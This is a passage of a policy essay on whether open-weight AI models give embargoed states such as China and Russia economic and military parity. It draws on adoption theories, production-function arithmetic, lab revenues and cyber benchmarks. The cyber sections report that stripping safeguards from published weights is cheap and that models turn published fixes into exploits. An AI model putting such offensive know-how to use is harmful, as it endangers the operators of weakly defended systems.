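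Japan is one of Ding's main examples. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for an IMF magazine, recalls that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan's strength in semiconductors and consumer electronics would make it the leading economic power, but it never did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* reports Ding's explanation that American companies used computers across more of the economy because the United States had a broad supply of software engineers and computer scientists. Ding calls this supply, and the schools and training behind it, "skill infrastructure".

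If Ding is right, open weights should help follower countries a great deal, because they can skip the invention and spend their effort on adoption. An insurance company, for example, needs engineers who can connect a downloaded model to its records, employees who can tell when the answers are wrong, and managers willing to reorganise the work, but it doesn't need anyone who can design a frontier model. A country with many such people could get more from a year-old model than a less prepared country gets from the newest one.

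Ding doubts that China is such a country. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* describes a 2023 paper in which he finds China much weaker at spreading technology than people usually assume. *Two Loops* (2026), however, a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models let Chinese manufacturers use AI cheaply in factories, logistics and robots, which strengthens the country's industrial lead. Both views can be correct, since a country can have excellent factories and millions of small firms that barely use software.

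Ding's theory is less useful to a state under embargo. Japan made its own computers in the 1980s and could have installed far more of them, but skills and habits held it back. A state that has the engineers but can't get enough chips won't fix that shortage with better training.

### When ten times the compute gives less than ten times the output

People who put more weight on compute expect most of the gains to go to whoever can run the most AI. Lennart Heim compares copies of a model to employees. On this view, a country with ten times the inference compute can employ ten times as many AI workers. How much more it produces depends on what those workers need from the rest of the economy. An AI system that designs drugs still needs laboratories and patients for trials, and one that plans deliveries needs lorries.

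Economists often describe such dependence with a production function. Let $N$ be AI labour and $K$ everything else, including people, machines and land. Output is

$$Y = A\left[(1-s)K^{\rho} + sN^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1-\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

where $A$ is the general level of technology and both inputs start at 1. The share $s$ is the part of national income that goes to AI labour at the start. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily AI labour can replace the other inputs. Below 1, the two are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the other. If a country gets ten times as much AI labour and nothing else changes, its output grows by a factor of

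$$\left[(1-s)+s\times 10^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The table gives the result for illustrative values. (At $\sigma=1$, the formula becomes $10^s$.)

| Ease of substitution | AI share 5% | AI share 20% | AI share 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.5$ (complements) | 1.05× | 1.22× | 3.6× |
| $\sigma = 1$ | 1.12× | 1.58× | 6.3× |
| $\sigma = 2$ | 1.23× | 2.05× | 7.5× |
| Perfect substitutes | 1.45× | 2.80× | 8.2× |

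A country gets ten times the output from ten times the compute only if AI does all the work or everything else also expands tenfold. When AI has a 20% share and $\sigma$ is 0.5, even unlimited AI labour would raise output by only 25%, because the supply of people and machines would limit production.

The same function can be harsh on a country that is short of AI. The 1.22 in the table assumes that the follower already has enough AI labour for AI to earn only 20% of its income. The follower then produces 82% as much as a leader with ten times the AI labour. Now suppose that the 20% share describes the leader instead, and that the follower has a tenth as much AI labour. With $\sigma$ still at 0.5, the follower produces

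$$\frac{1}{0.8+0.2\times 10} \approx 36\%$$

as much as the leader. AI labour would be so scarce there that it took 71% of national income.

No economy is close to that today. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned revenue at a yearly rate of $105 billion in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number*. That is about 0.35% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, and some of the revenue comes from abroad. With a share that small, ten times as much AI labour would add only about 3% to output, even if it were a perfect substitute for everything else. Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's share because it leaves out other developers and the value users get beyond what they pay. The two companies' revenue is also growing fast, up from a combined yearly rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026, though Epoch AI expects such growth to slow as they become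 large.

The function leaves out two advantages of having more compute. First, it holds technology, $A$, constant, although a country could put its extra AI labour into research. If that made its economy grow one percentage point faster, it would be 22% ahead after 20 years, the same lead that the tenfold increase gives in the complements case with a 20% share. Some of its discoveries would spread abroad, but it would use them first. Second, a country with more compute can produce better models as well as run more copies, and a better model can do jobs that no number of weaker copies can. Both advantages grow as AI does more of the economy's research, so today's small share of income is a poor guide to the long run.

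### Many users, little revenue

China already has many AI users. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, more than a quarter of the country's population, according to figures cited in Epoch AI's October 2026 report on Chinese AI companies. Alibaba's Tongyi has about 170 million and DeepSeek 130 million, though many people probably use more than one. ChatGPT has around 900 million weekly users worldwide.

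Revenue is far less evenly spread. The estimates below, for September 2026, come from 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese summary of Epoch AI's report.

| Company | AI revenue, yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
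| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The six Chinese companies earn $11 billion between them, about 10% as much as the two American ones. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover access to their models and leave out other AI business, such as better-targeted advertising, so the true ratio is somewhat higher.

This is partly because Chinese consumers pay little. About 6% of MiniMax's app users subscribed in the first nine months of 2025, similar to ChatGPT's 5%. But the standard plan for its video generator cost as little as 55 yuan (about $8), whereas ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. MiniMax kept only 4.7% of its app revenue after direct costs.

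Companies that publish open weights also lose revenue to competing hosts. On 26 August, Z.AI released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between hosts. A day later, twelve competing hosts were serving it. By mid-September there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Z.AI. Total use of the model grew by 17% in 20 days, but Z.AI's share fell from 88% to 22%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

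Revenue understates what open weights contribute, because when a host undercuts Z.AI, the developer loses sales but customers gain, wherever they are. Investors have noticed that developers are in a weak position. According to Fortune (2026), shares in one Chinese developer fell 40% in two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI build-out at only 15 to 20% of the American level, even though Rhodium expects Chinese capital spending to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). Investment is a better guide to future capacity than revenue, because it includes spending by companies that give their models away. But Chinese developers also have less revenue to fund further investment, and those that can't cover their costs have a reason to stop publishing their weights.

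Some developers have already tightened their terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and take in over $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Reuters reported that Moonshot wants up to 30% of what the big American cloud companies earn from K3. The licence may be hard to enforce, since courts haven't settled whether copyright covers weights. The requirement for a separate agreement wouldn't apply to a company that runs K3 only for its own staff.

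### American companies use the free models too

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two congressional committees published a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026). The investigation found that companies from start-ups to the Fortune 500 were adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

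Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The food-delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything. The third company in the investigation is Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) lists coding among the uses that the committees found.

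Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and the committees acknowledge that much of the use is hard to track. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, explained the appeal of cheaper models to Axios, saying they are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less than frontier models.

American companies can give routine work to a free model and difficult work to Claude or GPT, so a better open model helps both the United States and the excluded state without changing the ratio of their AI labour. But the excluded state gains more from having open weights at all, because without them Airbnb could have paid a higher price for an American developer's closed model, while a company in an excluded state might have had nothing comparable.

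The committee chairs worry about the reverse problem, that American companies will come to depend on China. Their announcement, Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), presents adoption as a Chinese plan. They compare it with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months. The work would be expensive for the company, but six months is a short time for an economy, and the old model would keep working until it was replaced.

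### Russia: plenty of models, few chips

Russia has capable software companies and a large domestic market but lacks the chips to train frontier models, so its companies build on foreign weights. T-Bank, an online bank, based its T-Pro model on Qwen. Yandex, the country's leading internet company, said in 2025 that it had begun training YandexGPT 5 Pro from a Qwen model's weights. Starting from existing weights spares a company the most expensive stage of training. The company can then continue training on Russian text, adapt the model to its own tasks and run it on servers in Russia.

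Many companies skip the extra training and use Chinese models as they are. CNews' *Потребление китайских LLM в России выросло более чем в 11 раз* (2026) reports an analysis by MWS Cloud, part of the telecoms group MTS, that found Russian use of Chinese language models had grown more than 11-fold. MWS Cloud sells cloud services and benefits from such news, and the growth may have started from a small base. Still, The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026), citing the newspaper Kommersant, plausibly attributes the demand to the models' low prices and companies' ability to run them on domestic hardware. By December, according to CNews Analytics, Russian companies had moved on from debating whether to adopt AI to keeping their existing systems running reliably.

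Russia's reliance on Chinese models has some official approval. The state news agency Sputnik (2026) summarised a report in which experts from the Valdai Club, a Moscow discussion forum close to the government, recommend Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as especially attractive for a country with a chronic shortage of compute. They also want to learn from China how to run models on a mixture of chips, and suggest that Russian developers could help Chinese products enter the markets of other former Soviet states. Russian companies would then earn money from adapting and selling the models, and the research would stay in China.

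In September 2026 German Gref, the head of Sber, Russia's largest bank and a major AI developer, said that developing AI in the country was very difficult under current conditions. Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex, another leading Russian company, agreed. BFM.ru (2026) reported their remarks as an admission that Russia lags behind both the United States and China.

Chips are the main shortage. Reuters reported in November that Russian supercomputers run on outdated processors and that the country has no advanced chip production. Companies had been getting servers through parallel imports, which bring in goods without the manufacturer's consent. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports that this supply, once in the thousands, has fallen sharply. President Putin has also named an electricity shortage as an obstacle, one that China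 doesn't have.

War has made the shortage worse. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to Sber and Yandex in October. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought fire and smoke had probably seriously damaged all three of Yandex's supercomputers, including Chervonenkis, which ranked 19th in the world before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The cooling systems use outside air and may have drawn soot into the electronics. Cleaning could take months, and replacing the Nvidia chips could take years. These are outsiders' assessments, and Yandex may have lost less than they feared. Yandex could download Qwen again the same day, but it would have to wait behind other buyers for smuggled replacement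 chips.

Russia could rent some computing capacity from Kazakhstan, which Meduza expected to overtake it in AI computing as early as November. But the American rule on remote access also covers Russian companies, so a Kazakh data centre with Nvidia chips would need a licence to supply them with more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

Russia also depends on China to keep publishing model weights. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. RB.ru, a Russian business site, asked companies including MTS, Avito and Cloud.ru about the risk and found no panic. Their calm is reasonable in the short run, since they would keep the models they had downloaded. After a few years without new ones, Russian companies would have to train replacements themselves on the processors they have now, or pay China for access.

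### Gains in level

The gain in level is real, and a small number of chips can deliver much of it. If each of Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries needs 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, an H100 running Amazon's open model Ergo could handle at most about 170,000 a day, so the computation would occupy only one or two chips. The model needs more chips than that to hold its weights, and real throughput is lower, but two or three servers would probably be enough. A Russian bank or retailer can find that many, even on the grey market. A small Qwen model would need even fewer.

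A better model would add little to work of this kind, so an excluded state can automate much of it with models it could never have trained. It is more likely to be limited by the shortage Ding describes of people and companies able to reorganise their work around AI. A state with Russia's engineers should gain more than one with the same number of chips but few programmers.

### Distance from parity

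Open weights don't let an excluded state use as much AI as the leading countries, which can download the same files and run many more copies. Whether that gap prevents parity in output depends mainly on how large a part of the economy AI becomes. At AI's present share of income, a tenfold shortage of AI labour reduces a country's output by a few percent at most, and schools, machinery and institutions explain far more of the difference between rich and poor countries.

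A country with less compute loses more potential output as AI does more of the work. Suppose two economies are identical except that one has seven times as much AI labour, which is about the ratio of American to Chinese compute. If AI labour earns 20% of income in the economy with less of it, that economy produces 17% less than the other when AI and the remaining inputs are complements ($\sigma=0.5$), and 55% less when they are perfect substitutes. China could offset some of the loss in the first case, because it has many factories and engineers, the inputs that would limit what more AI labour could produce. Russia has fewer of those inputs and a much greater shortage of chips, so it could become considerably more productive with Chinese models and still fall further behind the countries that can run more of them.

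## Military parity: what open weights change and what they do not

Armed forces can download the same open-weight models as banks and retailers and run them on networks with no internet connection. This gives them an extra reason to want open weights, since no general staff would send its plans to a rival's data centre. How much they gain depends on how many chips the task needs and how much soldiers have to change the way they work.

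### Military uses by the chips they need

A drone needs only a small vision program to recognise vehicles, not a large language model. The program has to run on board because the enemy may jam the drone's radio link. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells for robots. Translation doesn't take much hardware either. A language model with 4 billion weights takes up 2 GB at 4-bit precision and can run on a laptop.

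Staff work, such as summarising reports or drafting orders, can use a much larger model without needing many chips. One server with eight H100s has room for Amazon's Ergo and about 44 chat requests at once. That would probably serve a headquarters of several hundred people.

Continuous analysis of sensor feeds takes far more, since the cameras never stop. Suppose a model that does as much arithmetic per token as Ergo examines one image a second from each of 10,000 cameras, and that each image takes 1,000 tokens. It needs

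$$10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 1.1\times10^{11} = 1.1\times10^{18}\text{ operations a second}$$

which is about 560 H100s at full speed, or 850 at a more realistic 65% of it. An army could reduce this a lot by having a small program discard the empty images first. It would need more chips again if it wanted the model to compare each image with those of previous weeks.

A single cyberattack is cheap by comparison. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which each model could use up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network. An attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running 10,000 attempts with Ergo would occupy about 640 H100s for a day at full speed, even without reusing any cached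 input.

A state runs short of chips when it tries to continuously search all the software its rivals use for vulnerabilities. More chips also allow longer attempts, and Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found that models' hacking results improve sharply with a larger token budget, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

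Weapons research has no natural limit. Designers could set thousands of agents to work on a new missile, simulate every variant and train specialized models on the results. A state with ten times as many chips could explore many more designs, and it might have better models than any that have been published. The state would also need laboratories and test ranges, which Gilli and Gilli found to be essential for imitators.

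### Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that an army can adopt an innovation only if it has both the money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change its recruiting, training and operations to suit it. He calls this adoption capacity.

The financial side depends on what each unit costs and whether the technology has civilian uses. Railways spread quickly because merchants wanted them too, while stealth aircraft, which have no civilian market, have been exceptionally hard to copy. The organisational side depends on whether a military must rethink its main task or take status away from powerful groups such as fighter pilots.

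Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was so committed to battleships that it first used the planes mostly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union could afford to build carriers but failed to master them despite decades of trying.

Expensive innovations that fit how armies already operate therefore tend to keep rich armies ahead. Innovations that require a large reorganisation are more likely to change which army is strongest, because the leading army often sees no reason to reorganise.

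Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI before the release of today's kind of large language model. He argued that if armies could use much the same algorithms as companies, military AI would spread fast and nobody would keep a lead for long. But if the important algorithms were purely military, such as programs that coordinate a whole battle, the leading powers would keep them to themselves. He also noted that a finished algorithm can spread to armies that lack the computing power to train one.

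Open weights have brought the first future closer for everything a general model can do. They do less for the second kind of system, which needs secret data, links to an army's own weapons and protection against an enemy trying to fool it. The table applies the theory to each group of uses, and its entries are rough judgements.

| Use | Chips | Organisational change | What an excluded state is most likely to lack |
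|---|---|---|---|
| Target recognition on a drone | One small computer each | Small with a pilot in control, large for swarms | Drones in large numbers |
| Translation and staff work | A laptop or a few servers | Small | Very little |
| Continuous sensor analysis | Hundreds to many thousands | Moderate, since commanders must trust the output | Chips, satellites |
| Large-scale cyber operations | Hundreds or more | Small for an existing cyber unit | The best models |
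| AI-driven weapons research | As many as a leading AI laboratory | Large | Chips, the best models, test facilities |

Horowitz's examples fit the middle column. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone video, was fairly easy to introduce because it threatened nobody's career. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot, never got the funding to go into service, which Horowitz blames on bureaucratic resistance.

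Eight years later, the US military still has this problem. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military* examines it through the example of drones, drawing on interviews with American officials and members of the Ukrainian armed forces, among others. The Carnegie Endowment's summary of the paper (2026) attributes the problem to entrenched culture, slow procedures and a weakened industrial base, and predicts that only a total war would remove most of the barriers. An excluded state already fighting for its survival may therefore put a mediocre model to military use sooner than a richer state at peace adopts a good one.

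Horowitz has a similar worry about China. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he suggests that American companies may make the breakthroughs while the US government is slow to use them, and that China could get there later but adopt faster. *Engines of power*, a study of electricity and AI, gives more weight to the economy, arguing that a general-purpose technology takes a long time to transform armed forces and favours those backed by a strong industry in that technology. By that reasoning, the shortage of chips in China's civilian economy will eventually weaken its army too, however quickly its officers adapt.

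### Tenders, papers and fielded systems

China's army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its requests to suppliers, so outsiders can see what it wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024. The researchers found interest in unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets on land, at sea and in space, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

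Some requests name open-weight models. Taiwan News reports that Reuters found DeepSeek in about a dozen tenders from PLA-linked organisations in 2025. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) lists later examples from the congressional investigation into Chinese models. In January 2026 the army wanted servers for a command information system that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it asked for comments on a project that would require DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to work offline. A July notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise attacks on computer systems, and another was for a model to help write medical records.

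Chinese military researchers also distil American models. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters that they had trained their own models on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Reuters drew on more than 80 papers and patents, some of which the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had compiled. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) explains that the method suits an army because the resulting models are small and specialised and can run locally on modest hardware.

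None of this shows that the systems work or even exist. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters couldn't determine whether all the products in an earlier set of documents had been built, and cautioned that a patent doesn't prove that a technology works. One 2024 tender was for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. CTech reports that Reuters couldn't determine whether anyone had supplied them. The congressional committees didn't identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

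Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, write that PLA experts imagine DeepSeek's technology being used throughout the system of command, communications, intelligence and reconnaissance. In Horowitz's terms, that would be among the most demanding changes a military could attempt. A tender for a few servers is weak evidence that it has begun.

There is little public evidence that open-weight language models have affected the fighting in Ukraine. Both armies use drones with some automatic guidance, but this relies on small vision programs. A Jetson computer in a Russian drone proves that an embargoed state can get the hardware, but not that the drone chooses its targets well. The Carnegie Endowment says that drones are becoming more autonomous but still need a lot of involvement from pilots.

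The best-documented attacks using open models are cyberattacks, and no government has claimed them. In September and October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days of each other. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, running on a DeepSeek model.

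An army that uses open weights doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. This matters more to other countries than to China, whose companies would probably have to help its army anyway. But a Russian general who used Qwen to plan operations would have to trust a foreign model. The congressional committees warn American companies that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and Russia would face the same risk.

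CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds that the PLA is looking for advanced American-designed processors and also using language models that companies trained on them. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites DeepSeek's models as an example of such models. A Chinese company can train a model on chips it bought legally, and the PLA can then download the model.

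### How far behind open models are at hacking

Cyber operations are the hardest test of parity, because the model itself carries out most of the operation and the opponent may have a better one. In the latest overall estimate of the gap between open and closed models, from October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

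AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a longer test, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking.

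That comparison covered open models only as they stood in early 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview abruptly raised the frontier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts it about seven months ahead of the previous trend on an index of some fifteen cyber benchmarks. Kimi K3, released in July, closed part of the gap. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it averaged 17 steps in a government test, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Later steps take more work and specialist knowledge, so the remaining gap is larger than the step counts suggest.

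Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August, and the model drew attention because it matched one that Anthropic had restricted over its hacking ability. The results below are from Z.AI's own model page, *GLM-5.3*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into working attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
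| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Reuters identified the Anthropic model as Mythos 5, while Z.AI's table labels it Fable 5. Either way, GLM-5.3 matched it only at finding flaws. CyberGym separates models poorly, since all eight in Z.AI's table scored between 77% and 85%. GLM-5.3 was far behind on ExploitBench, which separates them much better.

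GLM-5.3 still improved quickly. Its ExploitBench score was more than double that of GLM-5.2 after about two months, although Z.AI kept the same base model and changed only the post-training. A developer with limited compute can evidently do much to catch up in one skill by concentrating on it.

The congressional committees argue that a six-month lag is no longer a safe assumption in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Z.AI's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's index if Epoch counted from GLM-5.3's launch in August, because a lag of six to seven months would then reach back to before Mythos Preview was announced. But an average over many benchmarks can easily hide one skill in which a model is further ahead. Even on the committees'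 evidence, the lag was five months, and it was longer if counted from February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

A lag of six or seven months is long in this field. Lyptus Research estimates that since 2024 the length of hacking task that the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months. If open models follow the same path 6.5 months later, the leader's models can handle tasks

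$$2^{6.5/5.7} \approx 2.2$$

times as long. The tests may also flatter every model. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who respond to an attack, and models pay no penalty for setting off alarms.

### When a developer removes a skill before publishing

Foreign users of an open model can get a less capable version than its developer has. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's own test of attacks on real software flaws. The published model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3.

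The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left a model far more capable than anything Moonshot had published before. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also open, scored 85.7% on the same test, so users could recover about half of the lost skill by downloading that model instead. Z.AI instead planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security companies access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The congressional committees estimate that a user can strip such safeguards from published weights for a few thousand dollars of compute.

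If developers removed more, the main effect would be to give China an advantage over other excluded states. Moonshot has trained a version that scores 90.5%, and the Chinese government could ask for it, but Russia or Iran could not count on getting it. Z.AI may already have contacts with the Chinese military. The congressional committees say with "moderate confidence" that visits to its headquarters by people linked to a PLA cyber unit indicate a channel between the two, though they do not say what the visitors discussed.

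### Whether a lead of months decides the contest

In a direct contest, each side cares only about being better than the other. The newsletter Noahpinion argues that this could make a lead in hacking decisive. If the side with the best model can break into any system that a weaker model defends, it can do great damage, and the victim can't retaliate in kind because the stronger model also protects the attacker's systems. A large and lasting lead could then shift the balance of power between the United States and China.

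A lead also gives defenders time. Suppose that the leader can find a new class of flaws today, needs $R$ months to repair its systems, and has a rival who gains the same ability after $L$ months. The leader is exposed for

$$\max(0,\; R-L)$$

months. With a lag of 6.5 months, a company that installs repairs within weeks is safe from this class of flaws before the rival can exploit them. A power station that can update its controls only once a year may be exposed for more than five months. AISI likewise describes the lag as a window in which defenders can prepare.

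A published security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, so a follower with an open model doesn't have to discover the flaw itself. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Leaders can limit this risk by delivering fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

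The opposite argument is that an attacker often needs much less than a defender, because the defender has to protect every system while the attacker may need only one way in. The same can be true of physical attacks. Ukraine has far less AI compute than the United States, but its drones still damaged some of Russia's most important data centres.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), show that whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on how much both sides invest. In their model of a land invasion, small armies can't cover a long border, so an attacker that concentrates its forces will find a gap. Once both armies are large enough, the defender can hold the whole line. They expect the search for software flaws to follow the same pattern, with growing investment helping attackers at first and defenders later.

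A simplified version shows why. If a program has $N$ flaws, the attacker finds each one with probability $p$ and the defender finds and repairs each one with probability $q$, the attacker can expect to have

$$N\,p\,(1-q)$$

usable flaws. When both sides search equally hard, this becomes $Np(1-p)$, which rises until each side finds half the flaws and then falls towards zero.

But the two sides may not put in equal search effort. The next table assumes there are 100 flaws, and in its last two columns one side searches ten times as much as the other.

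| Share of flaws the stronger side finds | Equal sides | Weaker side attacks | Stronger side attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 3.3 | 47 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 1.3 | 70 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 62 |

An excluded state with a tenth of the leader's effort can expect to find few usable flaws, but it may need only one. If the leader finds 95% of the flaws, the excluded state still has a 73% chance of finding at least one that the leader missed. If the leader finds 99%, that chance falls to 31%. The excluded state does much worse as a defender. More AI on both sides makes it more exposed until the searches are nearly complete, and even then most of its flaws remain open to the leader.

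The numbers are based on the assumption that the two sides search independently. If both use the same open model, they will often find the same flaws, which helps a defender who looks first. Defenders also have the source code of their own systems, while attackers often don't. But programmers keep adding flaws with new code, so defenders have to keep searching.

A state that can cause damage with a cyberattack may still struggle to use that ability as a deterrent. It can display its missiles to support a nuclear threat, but revealing a secret way into a power grid gives the owner a chance to close it. Cyber threats therefore work better when the target believes that the attacker has many ways in or can quickly find new ones, and cheap open models make that more plausible. China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so they don't need AI parity to deter an invasion. They would have more reason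 to worry if a rival's sensor analysis became good enough to track their mobile missiles or submarines.

### Which claims of parity hold up

The case for parity is strongest for tasks that a small or moderately good model already does well. An excluded army can translate intercepted messages or sort its paperwork almost as well as the American army, because a better model would add little. It can also get similar software for its drones, but the outcome of the fighting will depend more on which side can build and replace more drones.

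For sensor analysis, China is in a much better position than other excluded states. One percent of the 1.2 million H100e that its companies had acquired by the end of 2025 would be 12,000, about 14 times what the example with 10,000 cameras needs. A government can give its army priority for chips, so a shortage that slows the whole economy need not slow an important military project. Russia would have to take the chips from a much smaller stock, and Iran might not have enough.

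Open models let an excluded state reach the leaders' earlier level of hacking ability within about half a year. That falls short of parity but is enough to threaten poorly maintained systems. Government testers similarly judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had directed it there and given it initial access. A well-defended military network is a much harder target, and no public test has shown an open model breaking into one.

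Claims that DeepSeek has brought the PLA level with the US military go beyond the evidence, which is mostly procurement tenders and papers. The same evidence can't show that the PLA is behind, because both militaries keep their best systems secret. A state that relies on open weights is least likely to reach parity in weapons research, because the leading states can use unreleased models on many more chips, and the results may stay secret for years.
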